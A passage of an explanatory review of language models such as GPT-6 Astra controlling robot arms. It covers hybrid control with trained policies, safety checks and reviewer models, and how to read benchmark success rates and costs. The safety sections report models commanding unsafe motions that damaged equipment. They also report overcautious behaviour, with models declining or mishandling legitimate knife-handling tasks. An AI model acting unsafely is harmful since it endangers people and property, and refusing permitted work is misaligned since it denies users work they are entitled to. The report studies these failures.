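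Under direct control, Astra sent targets for the grippers and the wheels. In the second configuration, it could also call a trained policy and let it run for up to 300 simulator steps, or ten seconds. This setup follows *Harness VLA* (2026), a system that uses an unmodified VLA as a tool for the steps that involve difficult contact. Yao and colleagues tried it with π0.5 and with InternW0-Δ, a policy that also models how the scene will change. Both had trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. The figures are success rates:

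| Tasks | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Astra with π0.5 | InternW0-Δ alone | Astra with InternW0-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 46.7% | 41.4% | 53.0% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 11 short | 73.2% | 52.3% | 70.5% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 long | 27.3% | 33.4% | 40.2% | 42.0% | 40.4% |
| 4 high-precision | 11.3% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Each combination outperformed both of its parts overall. With InternW0-Δ, Astra succeeded in 96 episodes that it had failed alone and failed 49 that it had completed alone, a difference too large to be due to chance. The combination's 56.0% success rate is only slightly above the 55.3% of OpenWAM-α, the best trained policy on the leaderboard.

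The gains came mostly from long tasks and from tasks that need both arms at once. When Astra folded a pair of glasses and closed them in a case, its success rate rose from 20% to at least 80% with either policy. Under direct control, Astra got no new pictures until each command finished, typically after 1.6 seconds of robot time, whereas π0.5 got new pictures every second and InternW0-Δ three times a second. The longer wait matters most when something falls. In one direct-control episode with three detergent bottles, Astra placed the first within 11 commands. The second fell during the next command, which ran for over three seconds, and Astra spent its remaining 92 commands chasing bottles.

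The combinations also failed in some episodes where one of their parts would have succeeded alone, for reasons that an engineer could fix. Astra called the policy first in every episode and gave it about two thirds of the motion steps overall, largely regardless of how good the policy was at the task. On seven tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded at most 10% of the time, but Astra still gave it 60% of the steps.

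Astra also couldn't give the policy specific instructions. If Astra called π0.5 to seat a gear on its shaft, for example, the policy received only the instruction for the whole task, and it reported nothing back. When Astra took over again, it often commanded one arm without commanding the other to keep its grip. A dropped object or other disruption followed within two calls in 17% to 19% of these cases, compared with 7% to 10% when Astra made the same omission after a command of its own.

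The worst result was on a shopping task, where success fell from 60% of episodes with InternW0-Δ alone to 5% with Astra in charge. InternW0-Δ alone already needed more than 80% of the allowed time, and under Astra, dropped objects and repeated handovers used up the rest.

Using whichever of Astra and the policy did better on each task, and never mixing them, would have given 56.2% with π0.5 and 60.8% with InternW0-Δ. These figures are optimistic because the choice is made in hindsight, but they suggest that a sensible first step for anyone with a trained policy is to test it alone on each job and let the language model call it only for the jobs where it does well.

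EBench can't show how much time delegation saves because the simulator waited for every answer. But Astra made about 23 tool calls per episode with either policy, compared with 43 without one. If each call took the 32 seconds reported in *AgentRoboCritic*, the total wait would fall from about 23 minutes to 12. The block on the belt would still be gone long before the first call, but a policy that was already running could grasp it.

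### LAP and robots missing from the training data

A trained policy is fast, but it usually fails on a robot that is missing from its training data, and even a different gripper or a moved wrist camera can make it fail. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem is how VLAs express motion. Most learn to output codes that mean nothing in ordinary language, and learning them can damage the underlying model's general knowledge.

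LAP, released in February 2026, instead trains the network to describe gripper motions in words, such as "move forward 5 cm". Software generates these phrases from the recorded gripper movements, so nobody has to label the data. Each phrase gives the total movement over a short period, rounded to whole numbers. Like a gripper pose, it means the same thing for any arm.

Writing out phrases during a task would be too slow. Earlier models that generated actions as text produced between 0.2 and four commands a second. Zha and colleagues therefore use phrases only in training. Their model, LAP-3B, has a second, smaller network that learns to turn the main network's internal representation into continuous motion. During a task, only the smaller network's output goes to the robot, at 25 commands a second on one desktop graphics card.

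Zha and colleagues tested LAP-3B on three real arms that were not in its training data: a Franka with a new gripper and camera mounting, a six-joint YAM and a seven-joint Kinova. Each arm attempted two tasks, 20 times each. LAP-3B succeeded in just over half of its attempts, about twice the rate of the best comparison model, which had the same design and training data but represented motion differently. The publicly released VLAs, including a version of π0.5 tuned for a standard Franka setup, never succeeded.

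"Zero-shot" here means without data from that particular robot. LAP-3B had learned from many recordings of other arms, so its achievement is narrower than Astra's. The tasks were also fairly simple, such as pulling a tissue from a box or pouring from a bowl, and every robot had one arm. Harder tasks still needed demonstrations on the new robot. After 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, LAP-3B got about halfway through the task on average, and the comparison models needed roughly 2.5 times as many demonstrations to match it.

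### Will general models replace robot-specific ones?

Researchers disagree about whether models like Astra will eventually make trained robot policies unnecessary. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams in the weeks after Astra's release that it is "totally possible" that one large model will be very good at both reasoning and movement. The best argument for this is that a separate policy can't interpret much of what the planner instructs it to do. Yao and colleagues asked each system to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book, a combination outside EBench's tasks. Astra did it in all ten attempts without an example. π0.5 and OpenWAM-α failed all ten, either stopping after the bookmark or reaching for the pen first, even though both had trained on placing bookmarks on books and on handling pens.

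Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't "just take over everything" because it is too slow, can't react to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on board a robot. Robots would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. The measurements support his point about speed, since Astra would have to answer about 290 times faster to match π0.5, which means halving its response time about eight times.

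Distance also limits how quickly a remote model can respond. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a robot needed a fresh answer 83 times a second, the round trip to a data centre 1,200 km away would take up essentially the whole interval, even if the model answered instantly. This matters little for an arm that can stop when the connection drops, but a humanoid in the middle of a step can't safely stop.

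Isola argues for general models because they can spread easily to existing robots. Those robots need no new onboard processor, and they all improve when the model in the data centre does. Isola accepts that such control may be less reliable, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous, but suspects that both this problem and the slow responses can be overcome.

LAP narrows this advantage, at least for single arms. Being easy to connect also doesn't make a model good at using the robot. On simulated tasks for the GR1, a humanoid with many-fingered hands, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra succeeded in 19% of attempts, while two policies trained on data from that robot reached 57% and 61%.

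Shen's case seems strongest for robots that balance or handle moving objects, and Isola's for arms doing varied jobs at their own pace. Zhang's prediction may come true in a form that Shen would accept, with a small network still producing the fast motion. The first VLAs were also slow and too large to run on board. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot. Later designs such as π0.5 and LAP-3B attach a small, fast network to a larger one that interprets the scene. General-purpose models could get a similar attachment, or, as Yao and colleagues propose, smaller models could be trained on recordings of how Astra corrects its mistakes.

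## Preventing unsafe motions

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to control real robot arms, but stopped the tests early after it repeatedly commanded motions that were unsafe or made no physical sense. Some of these motions damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The team kept 33 trials, covering 12 tasks on three kinds of arm, and only one, stacking bowls, was a full success. The sample is too selective to give a success rate. Their impression was that Astra was more reliable at understanding the tasks than at carrying them out safely. They argue that a robot needs independent checks and a way to stop it, regardless of the model's output.

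By the time a language model receives the next image, a wrong motion has already changed the robot's surroundings. In a simulator, allowing more steps makes up for much of this. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that allowing Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo, because it could keep correcting itself. On real robots, safety and mechanical limits largely ruled out this approach.

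Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. The stronger models usually recovered when an action failed. Their low scores came mostly from errors that no further action could fix, such as knocking objects off the table, bumping a safe shut before everything was inside, and squeezing a pen lid by its curved surface so that it shot out of reach.

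Valid commands, such as closing a gripper on a pen lid or telling a robot dog to walk forward, can still cause unsafe motions. When Berman and colleagues had models steer a real four-legged robot around an office, people had to stop it in two cases where it was doing what the commands told it to do. In one, it was dragging the trash can mentioned earlier. In the other, Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table marked with a blue X, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table, and sent the robot charging at the door. People stopped it before it hit the glass.

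### Six checks for one command

Suppose an arm is holding a full mug of coffee, and the model sends it to the far side of a desk with an open laptop in the middle. The command should pass these checks, in this order:

| Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A missing number, or a height of 2.5 m where the model meant 0.25 m | A height of 0.15 m where the model meant 0.25 m |
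| Reachability | A point 1 m away, for an arm that reaches 85 cm | A reachable point inside the laptop's screen |
| Collision | A path through the screen | A path through a vase that the software has no record of, or a full mug passing over the keyboard |
| Speed and force limits | A swing that throws the coffee out, or a grip that cracks the mug | A slow push that sends the vase off the desk |
| Watchdog on sensor readings | Further pushing after the arm hits something | Coffee dripping onto the keyboard |
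| Person with a stop button | Whatever the person notices in time | Anything faster than the person's reaction |

If a number is out of range, the software can reject the command or clip the number to the nearest allowed value. Leet and colleagues used clipping. Clipping does no harm if the model commands an 8 cm gripper to open to 12 cm. But if the model specifies a point 5 cm below the table top, clipping the height to table level would press the fingertips against the table. For positions, rejecting the command with an error message seems safer, and it requires only one more reply from the model.

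Leet and colleagues also capped how far an arm could move in one command. With a cap of 10 cm, for example, a 40 cm move takes at least four commands. The model gets new pictures after each command, so a wrong target does less damage before the error shows in the pictures. The cap also makes the robot slower, and each trial allowed only 40 actions.

Zhou and colleagues check reachability at every small step of a motion. If either of two arms gets an invalid command, they reject the step for both. They warn that this doesn't guarantee collision-free motion, and Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about the RoboDojo interface.

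To check for collisions, the software needs a scene model, which records the shape and position of everything the arm could hit. The software also has to treat any object in the gripper as part of the robot. A gripper 20 cm above the table clears a 10 cm box, but a bottle hanging 18 cm below the gripper would hit the box.

Speed limits make the other safeguards more effective. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at 25 cm a second hits with a sixteenth of the energy it would have at a metre a second. If a person needs one second to react and press the stop button, the slower arm travels 25 cm in that time and the faster one travels a metre.

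A watchdog is a small program that halts the arm when sensor readings differ too much from their expected values. A typical one compares the commanded joint angles with the measured ones, since a growing gap usually means that something is in the way. A watchdog can also halt the arm when a camera stops sending pictures. It has to run on the robot's own computer, because a model that takes 25 seconds to reply can't stop the arm in time.

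The person is the only safeguard in the table that can recognise trouble nobody planned for, as happened with the robot dog. But supervising is hard, because the arm may stand still for half a minute and then move without warning, and a job can last an hour. The stop also has to leave the robot in a safe state, because cutting power to the gripper may drop the mug on the laptop.

### Telling the model to be careful

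Naming the obstacle in the prompt and forbidding the model to touch it did not reliably prevent collisions in *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 32 simulated tasks, such as putting orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle, and counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. Astra, with a library of saved skills and a trained policy for the grasps, avoided the obstacle in only 34.4% of episodes.

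Astra had noticed the obstacles. In the wine bottle example, it mentioned the bottle in its reasoning but then planned the shortest path, which went through it. The saved skills made the problem worse because they came from scenes without obstacles and Astra replayed them unchanged. Without the skills and the trained policy, Astra avoided the obstacle in 62.5% of episodes, though partly because many attempts failed before the arm reached it.

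Xu and colleagues then moved the rule out of the prompt. In their system, Astra proposes a route as a series of points, and separate software rejects it if the gripper or the held object would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. If the gripper stalls more than 3 cm short of a point, the arm halts and Astra plans a new route from there. When the gripper goes down to pick up or release something right beside the obstacle, another rule requires it to approach from the side away from the obstacle.

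With both rules, Astra avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of episodes, and its task success rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. It avoided the obstacle in 80.0% of episodes with the route check alone and 49.4% with the contact rule alone. On a real arm controlled by GPT-5.5, the share of trials without a collision rose from 45% to 82.5%, but the arm still hit an obstacle in seven of 40 trials.

### A kitchen robot that checks the whole motion first

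Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, gave the language model much less freedom. In their kitchen robot, Claude Sonnet 4 chooses no poses and receives no pictures. A depth camera and a trained detector find the containers, and software adds each one to a 3D scene model as a plain cylinder. Claude receives a list of the objects and, for an instruction such as "pour the water into the cup on the right", replies with the cup to pour from and the cup to pour into. If two cups fit the instruction, it asks the user which one is meant, and if that remains unclear, the robot does nothing.

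Software then rejects any request that has a missing field, a tilt beyond the allowed angle, or a cup that is not in the scene model. A valid request starts a prepared sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting back. The software replays each planned motion from start to finish in the scene model and sends it to the arm only if every part is reachable and free of collisions. Between risky stages, the arm returns to a pose the software has already found safe.

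Hong and colleagues ran ten trials of each pouring task on a real arm. They compared the full system with a hand-written script and with versions that lacked one of its parts:

| Task | Full system | Hand-written script | No prepared sequence | No safe pose | No retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring from one container | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several containers | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
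| Water, coffee beans and solids such as eggs | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Cluttered scene, everything combined | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each trial counts for ten points, so only the large differences mean much. Retries make the largest difference. The planner often rejects a grasp because the arm can't reach that angle or has too little clearance, but another angle works. Without retries, the first such rejection ended the trial.

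All five versions kept the same motion planner, so the experiment doesn't show how many accidents the checks prevented. The test by Xu and colleagues is better evidence on that.

The system also put an apple or an orange into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the camera software misestimated a position near the edge of its view, and the gripper hit something on its approach. The motion had passed the collision check because the path was clear in the scene model. Any collision check can fail this way when a position estimate is wrong, and a margin around each object only helps if it is larger than the error. The robot also pours in open loop, so it would miss a cup that somebody moved during the pour.

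### What is in the cup

That scene model represents a full cup and an empty one as the same cylinder. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark of hazards that geometry alone doesn't reveal, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. When told to put a phone in a bowl, which held water, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the phone in. Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A collision check would have passed both motions. The phone was a dummy and the liquids were fake.

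Zhu and colleagues count a dangerous motion, such as carrying milk over a power strip, as harm even when nothing breaks. By that standard, Astra caused harm in two of the 13 real tasks, Opus 5.5 in three, GPT-6.1 Sol in five and Grok 4.7 in ten.

Their remedy is a fast reviewing model that uses the current pictures to score each proposal for safety. It reviews the task before planning starts and every action before it runs. During a long motion, it also reviews each release or pour just before it happens. In one simulated task, the arm lifts a dumbbell to put it in a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket. The lift was safe when it began, but the release no longer is, so the software has to check again before the gripper opens.

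With this system, Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero in 276 runs, and average time per run for Astra and Sol rose only from 245 to 249 seconds. On the real arm, four of the five models caused no harm in any of the 13 tasks, though a model with a true harm rate of 20% would do the same about once in 18 tries. Grok 4.7 caused harm in five tasks, partly because its motion was erratic, and it hit the table and its own wrist camera.

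The reviewer may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the models that worked with it also received 13 written safety rules, including one against carrying open liquids over things that must stay dry. The models in the comparison runs received none, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules alone. In their logs, the reviewer blocked about half of the unsafe simulated tasks at the outset, and the planning models refused the rest. Xu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that written rules would be enough for avoiding obstacles, but such rules may be enough for recognising that a phone shouldn't go in water.

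### Rejected motions and necessary contact

A robot can avoid causing harm by refusing every task. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service that Zhu and colleagues also tested, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs, but it acted safely and did what the task required in only 28% of them. The four models that caused no harm on the real arm all fell short on the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and setting a knife down beside one. In some runs the model lifted the arm and then declined the task, and in others it put the knife far away. In simulation, Astra and Sol rarely declined such tasks.

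Filters that can only block or adjust a motion can also stall a job. AEGIS, an earlier system, edits each command from the trained policy π0.5 to keep the arm away from obstacles. On Xu and colleagues' benchmark, it raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5% overall but lowered it from 54.3% to 46.3% on two-stage tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to AEGIS being able to halt an unsafe motion but not propose a better route. Wide margins can also cause stalls. If software keeps the gripper 12 cm from every obstacle, the gripper can't pass between two bottles less than 24 cm apart, even if it would fit easily. When a motion is rejected, the sensible response is to tell the model why and let it try another route, with a limit on the number of tries.

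A rule against touching anything would also forbid grasping, so the software has to allow contact with the target during the last few centimetres, when the gripper is often closest to other objects. Each finger needs about 4 newtons to hold the empty tumbler from the earlier example, while pushing a plug into a socket can take several tens of newtons. A single force limit low enough to protect the glass would therefore stop the arm before the plug went in. It makes more sense to set a separate limit for each stage, keeping it low while the arm travels and raising it only during insertion, and only in the direction the plug has to move.

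## Measuring success and reading the reported gains

In November 2026, testers reported three success rates for GPT-6.2 Astra controlling a robot: 41% for a real robot with two arms, 61% for a simulated humanoid that the model had practised with, and 86% for the 500 simulated tasks of Liu and colleagues, with one attempt at each. All three figures can be correct because the tests differed, so a success rate means little without the details of the test.

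### What to check in a claim

These details explain much of the difference between published figures:

| What to check | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | In a small test, luck can shift the result by tens of points | Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76% |
| Full success or partial credit | A robot can earn points for touching an object it never lifts | On RoboDojo's precision tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 12.7 out of 100 but succeeded in 4.0% of trials |
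| Practice and retries | A second try can rescue a bad first one | The agent built by Tsui and colleagues solved 84.9% of its LIBERO tests with unlimited runs and 70.6% with at most ten |
| Cameras or exact positions | Finding the object is often half the job | Diffusion Policy stacked cubes 90% of the time with exact positions and 61% with pictures |
| Time | Two perfect scores can hide a large difference in speed | Opus 5.5 and π0.5 both succeeded in nine of nine trials, in 182 and 26 seconds |
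| Cost | The user pays for failures too | A $1 attempt that works one time in ten costs $10 per success |
| What the other systems received | Extra information can look like extra ability | On RoboDojo, the language models received descriptions of the tasks and the trained policies did not |

The choice of tasks also matters. The Galbot Team's 48% for Astra combined with π0.5 is about twice Astra's overall result on RoboDojo, but it comes from only the ten tasks the team selected. Very small gaps between models also get too much attention. When Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% on RoboColiseum and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%, 华尔街见闻 called it an upset, although each model had only one run per case.

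### RoboDojo, September 2026

In the RoboDojo comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 50 episodes at each of the 42 tasks, or 2,100 trials per model. Astra's average success rate was 22.48% and GPT-5.5's was 0.88%. The best trained policy, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. DeepSeek-Flash, another language model, reached 1.92% in a test of 420 trials.

RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five skill groups. The table shows success rates as percentages, with the partial-credit score in brackets. G0.5 is the trained policy that ranked directly below DM0.5.

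| Skill group | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | 30.5 (33.4) | 11.0 (15.8) | 12.8 (18.5) | 0.0 (0.2) |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0 (12.7) | 16.8 (24.8) | 20.4 (28.3) | 0.0 (0.4) |
| Long-horizon | 8 | 8.3 (21.5) | 19.5 (33.7) | 32.3 (44.1) | 0.0 (0.5) |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7 (43.0) | 47.4 (47.7) | 7.3 (8.6) | 1.7 (1.7) |
| Open | 8 | 31.0 (34.4) | 2.1 (2.4) | 1.6 (1.7) | 2.8 (2.9) |
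| Average of the groups | 42 | 22.48 (28.97) | 19.34 (24.90) | 14.88 (20.23) | 0.88 (1.13) |

The average weights each group equally, which helps DM0.5 because its best group is the smallest. If every task counted equally, Astra would lead by 22.5% to 17.2%. Without the open group, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. No trained policy reached 5% on the open tasks, so Astra's first place depends on including them. That group matters a great deal to someone who needs a robot to follow unfamiliar requests. For precise work or long sequences, G0.5 was the better choice of the two.

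With 2,100 trials, chance moves Astra's average by less than two points either way, so its 3.1-point lead over DM0.5 is probably not due to chance. A more serious problem is that the systems received different inputs, although they were scored by the same rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that they did not rerun the trained policies with the task descriptions given to the language models.

Nobody has run Astra without the descriptions, so how much they helped is unknown. They can't be enough on their own, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash also received them and failed almost everywhere. Many trained policies hardly respond to wording, so the descriptions might not have helped them much. A fair summary is that Astra with the descriptions did slightly better than trained policies with a short instruction.

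The policies' results come from the public ranking of 10 September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appeared in November, so this comparison does not show the current standings.

RoboDojo also has an official test on real robots, with 18 tasks. The trained policy OpenWAM-α succeeded in 24.4% of trials and π0.5 in 12.8%, compared with 11.9% and 6.9% in simulation. The tasks differ, so the higher scores don't mean that the real-robot test is easier. Astra has no official real-robot score because Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests after the unsafe motions described in the previous section.

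### AA-Robotics-Sim, November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, a test with physical robot arms in its own lab. A month later it released AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, the humanoid simulation with ten tasks. Models practise each task five times before ten scored episodes, which makes 100 scored episodes per model.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes | Average credit for a failed episode |
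|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Each full success is worth 100 points, so Astra's 61 successes account for 61 points of its 71-point average, and the other ten came from its 39 failed episodes. Fable 5.2 earned about as many points per failed episode, so Astra led because it succeeded more often, not because it got further when it failed.

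The standard for full success is fairly strict. In the coffee task, at least 150 ml of water must pass through the dripper, and the robot may spill no more than 5%. In the box task, the box must rest on the correct shelf with the robot's hands clear of it.

If Astra and Fable 5.2 were equally good, a gap of 18 successes would occur only about 1% of the time, so Astra's lead is probably real. The gap between 43 and 41 could easily be luck.

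Astra's 61% success rate also combines very different results across tasks. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model completed the walking task every time, which evidently gives Astra another ten successes. That leaves about 21 successes in 60 episodes on the other six tasks, such as loading a dishwasher and pouring water. The 21 in 60 is the more relevant figure for someone who wants a humanoid for housework. Comparing any of these figures with the 22% from RoboDojo does not measure progress, because the robot, the tasks and the practice all changed along with the model.

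### What twenty trials on a real robot can show

Real-robot tests are usually much smaller, since someone has to reset the table after each attempt. In September 2026 Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on robots, connected GPT-6 Astra to two YAM arms. Before each motion, the model received images from one overhead and two wrist cameras and returned gripper poses. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in eight. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

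A measured rate of 95% from 20 trials doesn't mean that the true rate is 95%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 successes in 20 trials, the interval is 87.7% ± 11.4 points, or about 76% to 99%. The formula pulls the middle of the interval towards 50%, most strongly when there are few trials. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give 85% to 105%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%.

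Toropov describes an October 2026 test at Toloka that also used 20 scenes per condition, so its results need the same treatment. The easier version had one object and one container, while the harder one had three objects and two containers, with an instruction that named the object and where it should go. One controller was a conventional program, written by GPT-6 Astra, that detected the objects, built a 3D scene and planned the motion.

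| Test | Controller | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, block into bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Robocurve, block into bowl | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| Robocurve, puzzle piece | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Toloka, harder test | GPT-6 Astra choosing each motion | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Toloka, harder test | Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
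| Toloka, easier test | Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 20 | 39–78% |
| Toloka, easier test | GPT-6 Astra choosing ready-made motions | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |

Twenty trials are enough to support the main findings here. Astra did better than Fable 5.1 on the block, far better on the block than on the puzzle piece, and better choosing its own motions than running its own program. The last comparison also used the same 20 scenes for both controllers, so the direct approach must have worked in at least 12 scenes where the program failed. Toropov says the program identified objects well but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps.

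Twenty trials are far too few for finer distinctions. Reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 95% one would take more than 400 attempts with each controller. The interval also accounts only for chance variation between trials. All the Toloka scenes were fixed, with one robot in one lab, so the success rate in a different kitchen could lie well outside the interval.

Ember-0, a benchmark by the robot infrastructure company XDOF, is a larger test on real hardware. It has 480 trials, 30 for each of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot. XDOF runs them on six identical workstations in a single day, and people label the grasping errors and collisions afterwards. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. Sampling error is about four points either way, so it can't explain the doubling on this set of tasks.

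GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done on Ember-0 before. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. For a single model, no successes in 143 attempts would put the upper end of the interval at 2.6%, so the first success is a real change. But the article doesn't give a success rate for either task, and "solved" could mean one success in 30 tries.

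### What a completed task costs

Testers often quote the cost of an attempt, but what matters to a user is the cost of a finished job, including the failures along the way. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, there are on average (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for every success. The cost per success is therefore

$$C = c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f$$

where $c_s$ is the average cost of a successful attempt and $c_f$ that of a failed one. If the two are equal, this is just the cost of an attempt divided by *p*. The same formula works for time. It also shows where improvement pays most. Going from 10% to 20% halves the cost per success, while going from 80% to 90% saves only 11%.

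In November, Playground, a company that ranks robot controllers, found that the best language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model tokens. At one success in ten, that implies about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt, if failures take as much time and money as successes. Most of the 30 minutes would then be time spent on failed attempts.

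| Test | Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, block into bowl | GPT-6 Astra | $0.94 | 95% | $0.99 |
| Robocurve, block into bowl | Claude Fable 5.1 | $2.12 | 40% | $5.30 |
| Robocurve, puzzle piece | GPT-6 Astra | $0.94 | 10% | $9.40 |
| Toloka, harder test | GPT-6 Astra | about $5 | 90% | about $5.60 |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks | Best language model, November 2026 | about $11.50 | about 10% | about $115 |

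The Robocurve prices are the least certain. They come from *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog that wrongly calls the tester "OpenAI Robocurve". The table also assumes that the price per run was the same for the block and the puzzle piece. On that assumption, each success with the same model was more than nine times as expensive on the puzzle piece as on the block, because the model succeeded less often on the harder task.

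These figures include only the model's cost. A person who needs two minutes to reset the table and earns $30 an hour adds $1 to every attempt, which more than doubles the cost of the block task. Failures can also break things. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time, but half of the failures break a $20 glass, the model costs $1.11 per success and the broken glasses add another $1.11. For a reliable robot, damage can easily cost more than the tokens.

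Letting a trained policy control the robot's movements reduces the number of calls to the expensive model. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes such a system on RoboMME, a benchmark of manipulation tasks that depend on memory. GPT-6 Astra chose subgoals, π0.5 carried them out, and a small fine-tuned model checked when each one was complete. The system succeeded in 79.13% of episodes and averaged 3.63 calls to Astra and 81 seconds per episode, or about 102 seconds per success. RoboDojo-RC uses different tasks, so the gap between 102 seconds and 30 minutes doesn't measure how much time the trained policy saves.

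### Playground's index and its projection for 2027

Playground combines many benchmarks into one rating, much as chess federations rate players. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. On 23 November 2026, language models held the first two places. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 2,051 points, about 800 more than π0, the top trained policy in the index in October 2024. That lead gives it odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0.

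Odds of 100 to 1 compare two controllers with each other but don't show how often either one succeeds. On RoboDojo in September, π0 succeeded in 1.5% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 22.5%, so Astra had a huge lead but still failed in more than three-quarters of its trials. Playground also reports a figure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

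Playground projects that in late 2027 the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each, if the pace of progress since September holds. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter, roughly 2.5 times faster and more cheaply than today.

The projected costs follow from the formula above. At $11.50 per attempt, a 90% success rate gives about $13 per success, and a 25% rate gives $46, a factor of 2.5 below $115. Playground assumes that the price and length of an attempt stay the same, so all the savings come from failing less. Cheaper tokens would reduce the cost further, and harder reasoning would raise it.

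The success rates are harder to defend. Going from one in ten to nine in ten means raising the odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1, or 81-fold. That takes more than six doublings in a year, about one every eight weeks. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time:

| Odds of finishing a task double every | Share of hardest tasks finished in November 2027 | Token cost per success |
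|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks (Playground's faster pace) | 90% | $13 |
| 4 months | 47% | $24 |
| 7½ months (Playground's slower pace) | 25% | $46 |
| Never | 10% | $115 |

The evidence for the faster pace covers about twelve weeks and comes mostly from two releases. According to Playground's own chart, the leading controllers stayed near 20 to 1 against π0 until early November. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1 eight days later. A curve that doubles every five weeks fits these points, but so would a one-time jump.

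Other tests confirm the size of the step. On Ember-0, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold in two months, equivalent to doubling in under six weeks. On the 500 tasks of Liu and colleagues, they rose five-fold between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But all these tests compare the same pair of models from one company, so they are little help in predicting how the next release will perform.

Another reason to doubt steady improvement is that an average success rate of one in ten may combine a few tasks that the model nearly always finishes with many that it never does. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra failed all ten tries at each of 15 of the 34 tasks in the demonstration experiment. If the hardest real tasks follow this pattern, raising the average would require the model to succeed at task after task that it now always fails, and some of these may need force control or speed that its commands can't provide.

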